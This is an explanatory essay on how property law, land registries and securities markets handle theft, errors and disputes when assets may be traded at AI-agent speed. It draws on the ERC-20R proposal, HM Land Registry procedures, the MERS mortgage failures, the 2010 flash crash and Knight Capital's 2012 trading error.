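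A single qualifying purchaser defeats the original owner's claim. Later buyers acquire their seller's rights, so they also take the record free of her claim, generally even if they have heard about the theft. Each resale is another chance for a qualifying purchaser to appear. If every buyer independently had a 20% chance of qualifying, the owner would have an 80% chance of keeping her claim after one sale, but only a 3.5% chance after fifteen (0.8^15). At one sale a second, her claim would almost certainly be gone within a minute. She could still sue the thief, and perhaps some of the early buyers, but only for money.

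She may not be able to follow the proceeds either. If a thief swaps her stolen token for a different one and sells that to an innocent buyer, another clause, reproduced in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Uniform Commercial Code*, bars her from using her claim to the first token to sue that buyer.

UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules of private law, recommends similar protection for buyers of digital assets. It reasons that people trade these assets almost instantly, often under pseudonyms and across borders, which makes it difficult to check for competing claims (McCann FitzGerald, *International draft principles to facilitate transactions in digital assets*). But this protection also makes fast trading more dangerous for owners. An AI agent that could check a long chain of sales in a second might weaken the argument for protecting buyers, but only if the record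 showed that someone disputed one of the sales.

According to the Maine presentation, this protection generally covers the electronic record and not the property it stands for, unless another law extends it. Buying a token labelled "Maria's plot" in good faith would not by itself give the buyer the plot, and land law would decide whether he got it.

A disputed asset is also harder to freeze and return if it can be divided. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R*, by the computer scientists Wang, Wang and Boneh (2022), proposes tokens whose transfers a panel of judges could reverse. The panel would simply return a unique token to its previous owner. With ordinary coins, a thief might keep half and send a quarter to each of two other accounts. The proposed program would freeze the matching amount in all three accounts, and would have to trace the coins further if they had been spent. One of the accounts might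 belong to an honest exchange. In the Binance case, the thieves used some of the stolen funds as security to borrow ether, so innocent lenders may also have been involved.

### Paying compensation afterwards

If the court applies a liability rule, Maria gets money and the last buyer keeps the plot, so the court does not have to recover the plot even if it is resold during the 300 days a decision can take. This is often the best remedy for shares or copper, because she can use the money to buy replacements.

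The award depends on which day's price the court uses. If the plot was worth $1 million when the forger sold it and prices are doubling every year, a similar plot will cost roughly $1.8 million by the time of judgment. An award at the old price would then buy Maria little more than half a plot. If prices grew 10% a year instead, it would buy more than nine-tenths of one. The court can use the latest price, but the plot would then need a new valuation.

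Under a liability rule, a claimant receives money instead of the asset, so she doesn't have to chase the asset. But she still has to collect the money, and because a thief can move money as fast as anything else, she may need an urgent freezing order against the defendant's bank account. Binance had a $1 billion reserve for security breaches, less than a sixth of what hackers took. Reuters' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026) reports that the company said its billionaire co-founder, Yi He, would cover all the losses, but most fraud victims have no such backer.

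It is safer to collect the money before anything goes wrong. If one sale in 100,000 is fraudulent and each plot is worth $1 million, a levy of $10 per sale would raise enough to pay every victim the full price. Some states guarantee land titles on roughly this principle. Whoever sets the levy has to predict losses, though, and one flaw in a popular AI agent could cause thousands of frauds in a day.

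Money from a fund cannot replace every asset. Maria, for example, might have chosen her plot because it is next door to her mother's home. Under the *American Cyanamid* test, courts already consider whether money would be an adequate remedy, so the same court can stop the sale of a home but leave a copper trader to sue for damages.

### Slowing transfers before anyone complains

A challenge window is a fixed period after a transfer during which someone can contest the transfer before it becomes final. Wang and colleagues suggest a window of about four days. A victim files evidence and a deposit, which she loses if the judges find the evidence unconvincing. The judges take a day or two to decide whether to freeze the tokens, then hold a trial that may last weeks or months. The freeze has to happen within the window, so a victim may have only two days to notice the theft and apply for one.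 That is enough time for Maria's agent, which checks hourly, but not for someone in hospital whose agent has stopped working.

A window for reversing payments can invite fraud if no judge reviews the reversals. Wang and colleagues discuss an earlier design in which the sender could recall a payment at any time for 30 days. Bob could pay Alice for work, wait until she had finished it, and take his money back on day 28. Requiring evidence for a reversal prevents this but gives judges more work, so solving the problem of speed can worsen the problem of volume.

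Leaving $1 million idle for four days costs an honest trader about $1,100 at a 10% yearly return and about $11,000 at 100%. If each theft would cost the owner the full value of the asset and the delay would stop every theft, then at the lower return the delay saves more than it costs only when more than about one transfer in 900 is a theft. At the higher return, the threshold is about one in 90. At the fraud rate in the earlier example, one in 100,000, a $10 levy on each transfer would cover the losses and cost far less than the delay.

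Wang and colleagues' proposed design avoids some of the delay. A buyer who pays with something irreversible must wait four days to be sure of keeping what he bought. Two people who swap reversible tokens can settle at once, because if one transfer is undone, the other party can ask the judges to undo the matching one. Wang and colleagues expect this to encourage issuers to make more tokens reversible. Their prototype is not evidence that traders would want the design, and a long chain of swaps could still produce a long chain of requests for reversal.

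A register could also limit transfers. If it allowed only one sale of each plot a day, a plot could be resold at most 300 times during a 300-day case. Limiting the value transferred can help too. A cap of $100 million an hour would have held the Binance thieves to less than 2% of what they stole in the first hour, provided they could not switch it off. They had taken over the system that authorised Binance's transactions, so the cap would have had to be enforced outside that system.

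Homes are the best candidates for rules that slow sales. Their owners seldom sell in a hurry, may not watch the register, and often value them above market price. A family can keep living in a house during a week's wait, so the delay leaves little property idle. It would hurt a few sellers, such as someone who needs the money for urgent medical treatment. The law could let them ask for a faster sale after a human official had confirmed their identity, though fraudsters would then target that exception.

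The main objection to all these measures is that trade will move to places without them. THORChain, an online exchange that describes itself as decentralised, has continued to handle funds from the Binance theft, although the FBI asked services like it to block the thieves' addresses. Estimates that may count some money twice put the total at more than $600 million by late November. Its co-founder, Chad Barraford, argues that if THORChain closed, criminals would go elsewhere. The day after the theft, The Straits Times quoted an industry executive as saying that thieves can typically launder such money only in the first few hours. Four weeks later the thieves were still laundering it, so delay had made laundering harder but had not stopped it.

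The objection is much weaker for land, because nobody can move Maria's plot to another country's register, whereas thieves can send bitcoin to another exchange in seconds. If her country's register became slow, agents could still trade contracts that rise and fall with the plot's price, or shares in a company that owned it. They could make a million of these trades a day without changing the plot's owner.

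## How land registers handle transfers and contested titles

Maria's imaginary register records a sale within seconds. Real land offices take much longer, partly because they do two different jobs. Updating an entry is mostly clerical. A caseworker or a program checks that the form is complete and that the seller is the registered owner. Deciding which of two people owns a piece of land takes evidence and judgement, since the answer may depend on an old deed, a neighbour's memory or the position of a fence. Software already does much of the clerical work, so whether land offices could keep up with AI agents depends largely on how often a transfer leads to a dispute.

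### Recording deeds and registering title

Most of the United States uses deeds recording. A county office stores and indexes copies of deeds and mortgages but doesn't guarantee that they're valid. A forged deed can be filed alongside genuine ones, and if there is a dispute, a court decides what the documents prove. A careful buyer therefore pays for a search of earlier sales and usually buys insurance in case it missed something.

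England and Wales use registration of title, in which the entry itself makes someone the legal owner. A buyer can mostly rely on the current entry instead of the history behind it. The state pays an indemnity to people who lose money because of a mistake in the register. Title registration requires more checking before an entry changes than deeds recording does, which leaves more of it until somebody sues.

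### An ordinary sale in England and Wales

Suppose Maria wants to sell her plot in Leeds. The buyer's lawyer first orders an official copy of her entry and searches for competing applications. HM Land Registry, the government office that keeps the register, answers 92% of such requests within a day. The search can also give the buyer priority over anyone else's later application for 30 working days, without a judge's approval.

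The buyer then pays Maria, takes possession and pays the tax on the purchase. His lawyer applies to change the register only after that. If something is missing, a caseworker asks for it. Under HM Land Registry's *Return and rejection of applications for registration*, the application keeps its place in the meantime unless staff reject it. Once everything is in order, the caseworker enters the new owner's name.

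In October 2026, HM Land Registry was handling about 358,000 applications a month to change existing titles. It completed 36% within a day, but 34.5% took more than three months. Software completes just over 30% on its own within minutes. These are simple requests, such as removing a mortgage that the owner has paid off. They also include removing a dead co-owner's name, according to HM Land Registry's *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025). The rest, which include transfers of ownership, typically take ten weeks, and some take eleven months. Another 32,000 applications a month are for more complex work, such as registering land for the first time or dividing a plot, and most take between six months and a year. More than half of these complex applications arrive with errors or gaps, so hiring more caseworkers would remove only part of the delay.

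Automation is growing. The housing minister, Baroness Taylor (2026), in *Land Registry*, put the automated share of applications at 23% for the year to March 2026, including applications to create titles. HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) counts 4.6 million register changes in that year and 587,000 applications to change existing titles still waiting at the end of it. That backlog is about a month and a half of work, but a third of applications take at least twice that long because easy ones are processed quickly while hard ones accumulate. In Scotland, which has a separate land registry, Registers of Scotland's *Casework turnaround times* shows 85% of applications processed within 35 working days in May 2026.

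The law limits the harm from these waits by protecting a valid application from the day it arrives. A buyer whose lawyer applies in March does not lose the house to someone who applies in April, even if a caseworker reads neither application until December. Still, people asked for a free fast track about 424,000 times last year, which suggests that waiting often causes trouble. Quick resales would also be awkward to process, because fifteen sales of one plot would produce fifteen applications, each depending on the one before it.

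Slow processing happens to give owners time to object. More than 900,000 people have signed up for a free service that alerts them as soon as someone applies to change the entry for a property they are watching. If a forger tried to transfer Maria's plot, she might have weeks to stop him. She would lose that time if software approved transfers in minutes. Solicitor News' *Land Registry pledges near instant property updates through full automation by 2035* reports that the registry aims to automate almost all simple changes by 2035. A fixed challenge period could preserve the owner's chance to object, even if it were much shorter than ten weeks.

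Denmark moved its land register online in 2009, and software now approves most applications, including many home sales, without anyone reading them. Staff at a specialised court handle the rest. When the system opened, they couldn't keep up with the applications the software passed to them, and long delays followed.

### When somebody objects

With a few exceptions, anyone may object to an application to HM Land Registry in England and Wales. *Practice guide 37*, published by the registry, illustrates the procedure with an invented dispute between neighbours on Steep Hill. Anne, at number 123, says a strip of land belongs to her because a 1956 conveyance included it and in 1999 she bought all the land in that conveyance. The register shows the strip as part of number 125. Oliver, who lives there, replies that he has used it as his garden for 15 years.

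1. Anne applies to correct both entries, and the registry notifies Oliver.
2. Oliver objects in writing and gives his grounds. If the objection could not possibly succeed, the registry cancels it and goes ahead.
3. Otherwise the registry tells Anne about the objection and cannot complete her application until the two of them, or a tribunal, have dealt with it.
4. If both want to negotiate, they usually get six months. Staff ask about progress after three months and again after five, and either side can end the talks at any time.
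5. If they don't agree, the registry must send the case to the Land Registration Division, an independent tribunal, with a short summary of the facts.
6. The tribunal decides who is right or tells one of them to start a court case, and the registry then acts on the result.

The registry may tell Anne and Oliver what it thinks of their chances, but its view doesn't bind them or the tribunal. The clerical office thus decides only whether an objection is hopeless. According to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The work of the Land Registration Division*, a single judge hears each case, visits the site where necessary and gives a written decision. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *History of the Land Registration Division* explains that the courts have confirmed that this process covers the substance of a dispute, so the judge can settle who owns Oliver's garden as well as whether Anne filled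 in the form correctly. The average time this takes seems to be unknown. In *First-tier Tribunal*, Freer (2023), answering a parliamentary question as a justice minister, said his department held no such figure for the property tribunal.

An objection costs the objector very little because it blocks the application without a court order or an undertaking in damages. To discourage abuse, the law makes anyone who objects without reasonable cause liable for the resulting losses. Even so, a weak but not hopeless objection could delay a sale for months, and AI could write many of them.

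The registry sends the tribunal more than 1,100 cases a year, or about 240 for every million of its 4.6 million register changes. Land therefore produces far more work for judges than the earlier worked example, which assumed that one case per million transactions would need a judge. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judges and Registrars of the Land Registration Division* lists six salaried judges and 34 part-time ones. If applications rose a thousandfold and the rate stayed the same, those 40 judges would receive more than a million cases a year.

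The rate would almost certainly fall, though. Many of the tribunal's cases concern boundaries, rights of way or family claims to a share of a house, and their number depends more on the number of plots and neighbours than on how often plots are transferred. If agents sold number 125 a hundred times, there would still be only one disputed strip of garden. Forged transfers are an exception, because each additional sale gives a forger another chance.

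### What the state pays for mistakes

If a forged transfer gets through, whether English law applies a property rule or a liability rule depends partly on who occupies the land. An innocent registered owner who is in possession usually keeps it, unless he was careless or it would be unjust to let him, and the state compensates the original owner. If he isn't in possession, the original owner will usually get the land back, and the innocent buyer can claim compensation. Agents that resell a plot every four minutes never occupy it, so Maria would have a good chance of recovering hers.

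HM Land Registry paid £2,441,709 on 775 claims in 2025-26, including legal costs, though the financial review in the same document gives £1.6 million for 948 claims. Only five of the 775 claims involved fraud, but they accounted for 38% of the money. The largest payment was £580,183 for a forged transfer. The total comes to about 53p for each of the 4.6 million register changes. The registry recovered £112,192 from people who were at fault, so the public bore nearly all of the cost.

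That is very cheap insurance, but a faster register might not be as cheap to insure. Caseworkers catch some frauds before they reach the register, and last year they cancelled suspicious applications involving about £60 million of property. One group used false names in 29 applications across London and the South East before a tip from the public exposed it, and an AI agent with the same plan might file 29,000 applications in an afternoon.

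Fast-rising land prices would erode the indemnity, just as they would erode a court award based on an old price. If the original owner doesn't get the land back, the law caps her payment for the land at what it was worth when the mistake happened, although she can also receive interest.

### How American lenders built a faster register

American lenders tried putting a fast private register on top of slow public ones, and it went badly wrong after 2008.

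A home loan in the United States consists of a note, which is the borrower's promise to repay, and a mortgage, which gives the lender a claim on the house if the borrower doesn't. By the 1990s lenders were selling many loans soon after making them, so that banks could bundle them into securities. A loan might have three or four owners within months. Each sale traditionally called for a written assignment of the mortgage, which the buyer filed with the county for a fee of perhaps $30, and some counties took a long time to process it.

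In the mid-1990s large lenders, together with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-backed companies that buy home loans, set up Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems, or MERS, to avoid this. The county record named MERS as holder of the mortgage, on behalf of the lender and anyone who later bought the loan. Members could then sell the loan to one another any number of times, recording each sale in the MERS database instead of the county record. Lenders had registered about 60 million loans by the time of the financial crisis. If they avoided two county filings per loan, at $30 each, the industry saved $3.6 billion.

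MERS had only a few dozen employees. Its members entered their own data, and more than 20,000 people who worked for those members could sign documents as officers of MERS. An entry in the database did not transfer a loan. The loan's seller still had to sign the note over and deliver it, and in the rush some sellers left the buyer's name blank or lost the paper. This rarely mattered while borrowers kept paying, but when millions of them stopped, lenders had to show that they were entitled to foreclose.

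In roughly half the states a lender must go to court to foreclose. Most borrowers don't contest the case, so the judge relies on an affidavit in which an employee of the lender swears to know from the records how much the borrower owes and who holds the loan. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute. He had not checked most of what he swore to. Staff at another company, DocX, signed other people's names on more than a million mortgage documents. Many of these went into county records, so some of the papers meant to fill gaps in the public record were false. The company's former president pleaded guilty to fraud in 2012.

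The law required a person to check the facts before signing, but the lenders had people sign without checking. A rule that a human must approve every decision by an AI adjudicator could fail in the same way if one official had to approve 10,000 a month.

Several big lenders halted foreclosures in late 2010, when the practice became widely known. Federal regulators then ordered consultants to review individual cases to find which borrowers the lenders had harmed. By early 2013 the consultants had charged nearly $2 billion, and the regulators abandoned the review for most of the lenders. They instead sorted 4.2 million borrowers into broad categories and paid them between $300 and $125,000 each, for a total of $3.6 billion, or about $860 on average. Many of these payments went out without anyone having decided whether the lender had wronged the borrower.

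In *U.S. Bank v. Ibanez* (2011), the highest court in Massachusetts held two foreclosures void because the banks could not show that they held the mortgages when they sold the homes. One bank's written assignment was dated more than a year after the sale. In another case that year, a bank had foreclosed about a month before the mortgage registry MERS assigned it the mortgage, then sold the property to a man named Francis Bevilacqua. The court held that he had no title because the bank had none to sell. State courts also disagreed about MERS. Minnesota's highest court accepted its central arrangement in 2009, while Washington's held in 2012 that MERS could not have a lender's powers under that state's law if it had never held the note.

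Massachusetts eventually passed a law to protect people in Bevilacqua's position. Since the end of 2015, a former owner has generally had three years to challenge a foreclosure after the lender records a sworn statement that it followed the rules. After that she can't take the house back from a later good-faith buyer, though she can still sue the lender for money. In effect, the state added a challenge window and then switched from a property rule to a liability rule. (The sworn statement is, once again, an affidavit.)

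MERS was only partly to blame. Neither of the loans in *Ibanez* was in its name, and employees can sign affidavits without reading them under any system of records. Most of the borrowers had also stopped paying, so when the wrong bank foreclosed, the family usually could not have kept the house anyway. But MERS made it easy to trade loans faster than anyone checked the paperwork, and it postponed the checking until millions of loans failed at about the same time. The database might have worked much better if the law had treated its entries as the transfers themselves and someone other than the seller and buyer had checked them. Instead, the market relied on the database while the courts looked at a different record. An AI-run economy could repeat this mistake if agents traded claims to land on a private system while the public register still decided who owned it.

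### What a blockchain could settle

Some people propose putting land registers on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that nobody can secretly alter old entries. Georgia, in the Caucasus, has tried a modest version. Its land agency still decides who gets a title certificate, but it publishes digital fingerprints of the certificates on the Bitcoin blockchain so anyone can check whether a certificate has changed since the agency issued it.

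A blockchain can settle the order of entries. If an owner sold the same plot to two buyers on the same morning, everyone could see which transfer was recorded first. This would be valuable in a country where officials take bribes to backdate documents. It might also have helped with American mortgages if the law had recognised a transfer on the ledger as a sale of the loan, because lenders often could not prove who had bought a loan and when.

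Most land disputes involve problems that a blockchain would not solve. A thief who steals an owner's private key can sign a transfer that looks just like one from the owner. Better identity checks would help, but they don't need a blockchain. Since August 2025, HM Land Registry has been ready to accept electronic signatures from people whose identity a provider has verified in advance, for instance by comparing their face with an official document. Neither a blockchain nor an identity check can show whether a son bullied his mother into signing. A blockchain would also preserve any mistake in a recorded boundary.

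About 90% of the money paid in indemnities in England and Wales went on fraud, errors in entries and mistakes about the extent of a plot, which suggests that the order of entries matters little. Software might catch some of those errors as staff make them, but a ledger that nobody can alter would make the remaining ones harder to correct.

Inheritance is probably the hardest case for a register that nobody controls. When an owner dies, her signing key may be lost or held by whichever relative found it first. There may be two wills, one of them forged. Somebody has to decide who inherits and be able to change the entry without her signature. Once an official has that power, the register's security depends on him, and a forger can bring him a false will instead of stealing a key.

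## How securities records and market regulators handle errors at machine speed

Stock markets are the closest existing equivalent to an economy of AI agents under human law. Computers place most of the orders, and the fastest exchanges respond in under a thousandth of a second. On 7 April 2025 the American clearing house for shares processed 545 million transactions, a third more than its previous record, according to Crowdfund Insider's *DTCC Processes Record Volumes Across Services During Market Volatility* (2025). If one transaction in a million needed a judge, as in the earlier worked example, that day would have produced 545 court cases. In practice, brokers and exchanges resolve most trading errors themselves, under rules they accepted in advance.

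### Who holds the record

Suppose Maria also owns 100 shares in a listed American company, which she bought through a broker. The company's list of shareholders shows Cede & Co. instead of her. Cede & Co. is a name under which the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central securities depository, holds shares for the whole industry. DTC's records show how many shares each bank and broker has, and only her broker's records show that 100 of them are Maria's. DTC's parent company, DTCC, says it safeguards about 90% of all US securities.

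Under American law, Maria has a security entitlement. It gives her the dividends, a say in how the shares are voted and the right to order a sale, but she must exercise these rights through her broker. If the broker goes bankrupt and some shares are missing, its customers divide what is left, and an industry-funded scheme covers up to $500,000 of each customer's loss.

The industry adopted this arrangement because the previous one couldn't keep up with the growth in trading. In the 1960s messengers carried paper certificates between brokers, and so much paperwork piled up that the New York Stock Exchange closed on Wednesdays for about half of 1968 to let clerks catch up. Brokers later put the certificates in a central vault and transferred ownership by changing account entries. Unlike entries in the MERS mortgage database, entries in the accounts of DTC and the brokers legally transfer what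 they record.

Intermediaries also make it much easier to restore Maria's holding if someone forges her authority. Suppose a thief's agent sells Maria's 100 shares and other agents resell them fourteen times. The last buyer keeps his shares. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a broker that acts on an order its customer didn't authorise must restore the customer's holding, so Maria's broker buys 100 identical shares and tries to recover the cost from the thief. Nobody has to trace the originals. Because the broker owes Maria shares rather than a fixed sum, it also bears the extra cost if the price doubles during the dispute.

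The parties may well argue over whether a sale was authorised. If Maria gave an AI agent her password and told it to "tidy up my investments", an arbitrator might have to decide whether she authorised it to sell her shares. The decision takes months, but the shares can't get further out of reach in the meantime. Premise 2, the claim that assets will move too fast for human decisions, therefore has little force here. Premise 1 still applies, because a million such disputes would require many arbitrators.

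### Netting and settlement

Most trades never lead to a separate transfer of shares. The clearing house, a DTCC subsidiary called NSCC, steps into the middle of each trade, buying from the seller and selling to the buyer. At the end of the day it adds up what each broker owes and is owed. Suppose three brokers trade the same share:

| Broker | Bought | Sold | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 700 | 1,000 | delivers 300 |
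| Birch | 1,000 | 900 | receives 100 |
| Cedar | 900 | 700 | receives 200 |

They have traded 2,600 shares, but Ash delivers only 300 to the clearing house, which passes them on. With thousands of trades, far more cancels out. DTCC's annual report for 2025 gives a netting rate of 98.6%, so for every $100 of trades, only $1.40 had to change hands. At that rate, the record $5.55 trillion of trades on 9 April 2025 would have netted down to about $78 billion.

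American trades have settled on the next business day since DTCC and its members switched from a two-day cycle on 28 May 2024. Around then, about 2% of the deliveries that brokers owed the clearing house arrived late. The clearing house carries a late delivery over to the next day, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American market regulator, generally requires the broker to buy or borrow the missing shares soon afterwards. A 2% failure rate would be alarming in a land registry, but it's tolerable for shares because the clearing house guarantees the trade and holds members' collateral, which averaged $18.3 billion in 2025.

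### How exchanges deal with absurd prices

A common error is a trade at a price that makes no sense, perhaps because someone typed an extra zero or a program misread its data. Exchanges try to block such trades. During normal hours, most large companies' shares can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes, with a wider band near the close. If that average is $100, no computer can sell below $95. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses it for five minutes so that people can investigate. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index, which tracks about 500 large companies, halts the whole market for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day.

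Sometimes a company really has lost a fifth of its value, and the band then delays honest sellers, but a five-minute wait is a small burden. In a letter for the LULD Plan (the "limit up-limit down" scheme that sets the bands), the exchanges say the bands have reduced both sudden price swings and erroneous trades. The exchanges are assessing their own scheme, but the SEC has acted as though it agrees. In 2022 it approved a rule that sharply limited when an exchange may cancel trades during normal hours, since the bands prevent most of the trades that used to need cancelling.

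Cancellation still matters outside normal hours. Suppose a trading firm's agent sells 1,000 shares at $30 early one morning, a minute after they traded at $40. Under IEX's *Clearly Erroneous Rule*, a version of which every exchange has, the firm has 30 minutes to complain. An official compares the price with the last trade before it. For a share worth between $25 and $50, the threshold outside normal hours is 10%, so the official normally cancels a sale at $36 or less as clearly erroneous and lets a sale above that price stand. The official usually rules within half an hour, and whoever loses has 30 minutes to appeal to a panel of one senior exchange official and two people from uninvolved member firms. A failed appeal costs $500. The parties can still go to arbitration afterwards.

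The official may look at other circumstances, such as news about the company, but mostly doesn't have to ask what the agent intended or who was careless. A court would ask both questions. Skipping them makes a half-hour ruling possible, but it's also why the firm that sold at $36.01 gets nothing.

When at least twenty stocks trade at strange prices within five minutes, the threshold rises to 30%, and nobody can appeal a ruling that several exchanges have made together. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, the equivalent rule from the brokers' self-regulatory body, explains that so many trades may be affected that the market needs immediate finality. The people caught in the largest errors therefore have the least chance of a hearing. FINRA can also cancel several days of trades that all rest on the same false information about a security, but only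 before they settle, which now takes one day.

### 6 May 2010

These rules owe much to the flash crash of 6 May 2010. At 2:42 p.m. that day, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies was down 3.9% for the day. Five minutes later it was down 9.2%, and it then regained most of the sudden loss in about 90 seconds. The official account, as summarised in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, begins with an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the level of an index. The investor's program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster as panic pushed up the volume.

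At 2:45:28 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a futures exchange's software stopped trading in one contract for five seconds. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, reports that prices rebounded after the pause. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery. No human official could have decided to order a halt and then lifted it within five seconds.

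Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms switched off their programs, which left only "stub quotes", offers to buy at a penny that firms post to meet a formal duty and never expect anyone to accept. Automatic orders to sell at any price then executed at a penny. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that a person would probably have stopped those sales, while the programs followed their code.

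After the market closed, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade between 2:40 and 3:00 that was at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. This single decision cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. About 17 million trades took place between 2:00 and 3:00, so roughly one in 850 was cancelled.

The decision to use a 60% cutoff had some odd results. If a share stood at $40 at 2:40, someone who sold it for $15 got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 lost $23 because that price was only 57.5% below the starting point. A trader who bought at $15 and resold at $35 a minute later had the purchase cancelled but still had to honour the sale. Because the exchanges chose the 60% figure only afterwards, nobody could have known during the crash which trades would be cancelled. The regulators' preliminary report called for more predictable rules, and the present thresholds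 are largely the result.

Very few people sold at such extreme prices. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 prices. But a sale at 10% below the market can still hurt, and such sales were not cancelled. Many small investors had left "stop-loss" orders, which tell a broker to sell automatically if a share falls below a certain price. Schapiro (2010), in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, estimated that the fall triggered more than $2 billion of these orders. She calculated that if each one sold at 10% below the day's closing price, small investors lost more than $200 million. Listeners of the radio programme Marketplace (2011) said that some also faced large tax bills on the forced sales.

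Finding out what had happened took much longer than the crash.

| Response | Time after the crash |
|---|---|
| Pause in futures trading | during the crash |
| Decision on which trades to cancel | after that day's close |
| Preliminary report | 12 days |
| Final report | almost 5 months |
| Criminal complaint against a trader | 4 years 9 months |
| Guilty plea | 6 years 6 months |
| Sentence | 9 years 8 months |

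The trader was Navinder Singh Sarao, who worked from Hounslow in west London. He moved the price of futures by placing thousands of buy and sell orders that he didn't intend to carry out, a practice called spoofing. British police arrested him in April 2015. He admitted making at least $12.8 million this way between January 2009 and April 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention because he had helped the government so much. How much he contributed to the crash remains disputed, and the official report emphasized the large sale of futures. But he kept spoofing for almost four years after the crash, which had given regulators good reason to look closely at that market.

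### Knight Capital

The revised cancellation rules were severely tested two years later, on 1 August 2012. Knight Capital, one of the largest American trading firms, installed new software incorrectly and activated a defective piece of old code. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, its system failed to record when they were filled, so it kept trading and sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes. By the time staff stopped it, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News.

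Knight's trades involved 154 stocks, so the exchanges could cancel only trades at prices that had moved at least 30%. They cancelled trades in six stocks. Prices in the other 148 had moved too little, so those trades stood, though they were clearly a mistake. Knight lost more than $460 million and within days needed other firms to rescue it.

This result seems harsh but was probably right. The people on the other side had traded in good faith at fairly normal prices, and many had already made further trades relying on the first ones. The rule also put the loss on the only firm that could have prevented it. Firms that deploy AI agents could face the same rule, which would bind an agent's owner to whatever the agent agrees to unless the price is absurd. This would remove many disputes about what an agent was supposed to do, but it would be much harder on a pensioner whose shopping agent malfunctions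 than on a trading firm with risk managers.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that pointed to an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, according to the SEC (2013). More than 14 months later, the SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking a rule, adopted in 2010, that requires brokers to have automatic checks to block orders that are erroneous or exceed preset limits.

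### How regulators look for misconduct

The final report on the 2010 crash took months partly because regulators had to collect records from many firms in different formats. The SEC responded by requiring a Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that covers the American share and options markets. Exchanges and brokers have until the next morning to report every order and every later change, cancellation or trade, with the time of each. Each customer has a code, so an investigator can follow one person's orders across several brokers. The SEC adopted the requirement in 2012, but the industry didn't finish phasing in the reporting until 2024. In 2025, after complaints about privacy, the SEC let brokers leave out customers' names and addresses, so investigators now have to ask the broker for them.

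No one could read all these records, so software selects which ones people review. To spot spoofing, a program might search for cases where large sell orders push the price down, someone buys a small amount at the lower price, and the sell orders are quickly canceled. Cancellations alone prove little because they are common. Schapiro noted in 2010 that many high-frequency firms submitted 90 or more orders for every trade they made. Analysts review what the software flags and ask the firm for an explanation, and lawyers decide whether to bring a case.

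If, hypothetically, traders place 10 billion orders a day and surveillance software wrongly flags one in 10 million, analysts get 1,000 false alarms a day. If they have time to review only 200, someone has to make the software less sensitive, which lets some real offenders through. The number of cases then depends more on the number of analysts than on the amount of misconduct. A court that keeps its queue short by discouraging claims has a similar problem, although the people it turns away know they had a grievance, while victims of spoofing usually don't.

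Programmers also have to specify what surveillance software looks for. When Sarao was arrested, investigators knew little about how spoofers worked, and he explained it to them using videos he had made of his own trading. The government then reprogrammed its surveillance software, and prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen people, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. AI systems might find new schemes sooner, but AI agents might also invent them faster, and prosecutors would still need years to prove intent.

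### Overnight trading and tokenised shares

Officials have usually sorted out errors while the market was closed, but they will have less time to do so as trading hours grow. The main American exchanges were due to begin trading for 23 hours a day, five days a week, on the evening of 6 December 2026, with an hour's break for maintenance (ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026)). Brokers and private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of volume in the second quarter of 2026. With so few traders active, one faulty program can move prices further. In August the SEC approved temporary price bands for the night hours (SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026)). Nasdaq also plans to apply its cancellation rules at night, so someone will have to be on duty overnight to decide which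 trades to cancel.

Tokenised shares could remove the other pause, the day between a trade and its settlement. These are blockchain tokens that represent shares. In December 2025, SEC staff allowed DTC to issue tokens for securities it already holds, and DTCC planned to launch the service in the second half of 2026. The tokens are meant to carry the same ownership rights and protections as ordinary shares. Since the underlying shares stay in DTC's custody, an identifiable institution is still responsible for the record. Some other tokens that carry a company's name give the buyer only a claim against whoever issued the token.

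If traders used tokens to settle every sale immediately, they would lose the benefit of netting. Ash would need 1,000 shares ready instead of 300, and firms would need far more cash and shares on hand to support the same amount of trading. Officials would also have no time to cancel a trade before it settled. These are reasons to expect markets to keep some delay even when the technology doesn't require one.

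### Why this would be hard to copy for land

Price bands would not have protected Maria from losing her building plot, because they only block trades at unusual prices and the forger could sell the plot at an ordinary one. A band would also be hard to set, since a plot may not have sold for twenty years, while a large company's shares traded a second ago. A broker also couldn't make up for the forgery by buying her an identical plot. Exchanges can settle errors in minutes largely because they have reduced most of them to a question about price, but the dispute over the plot is about who owns it.

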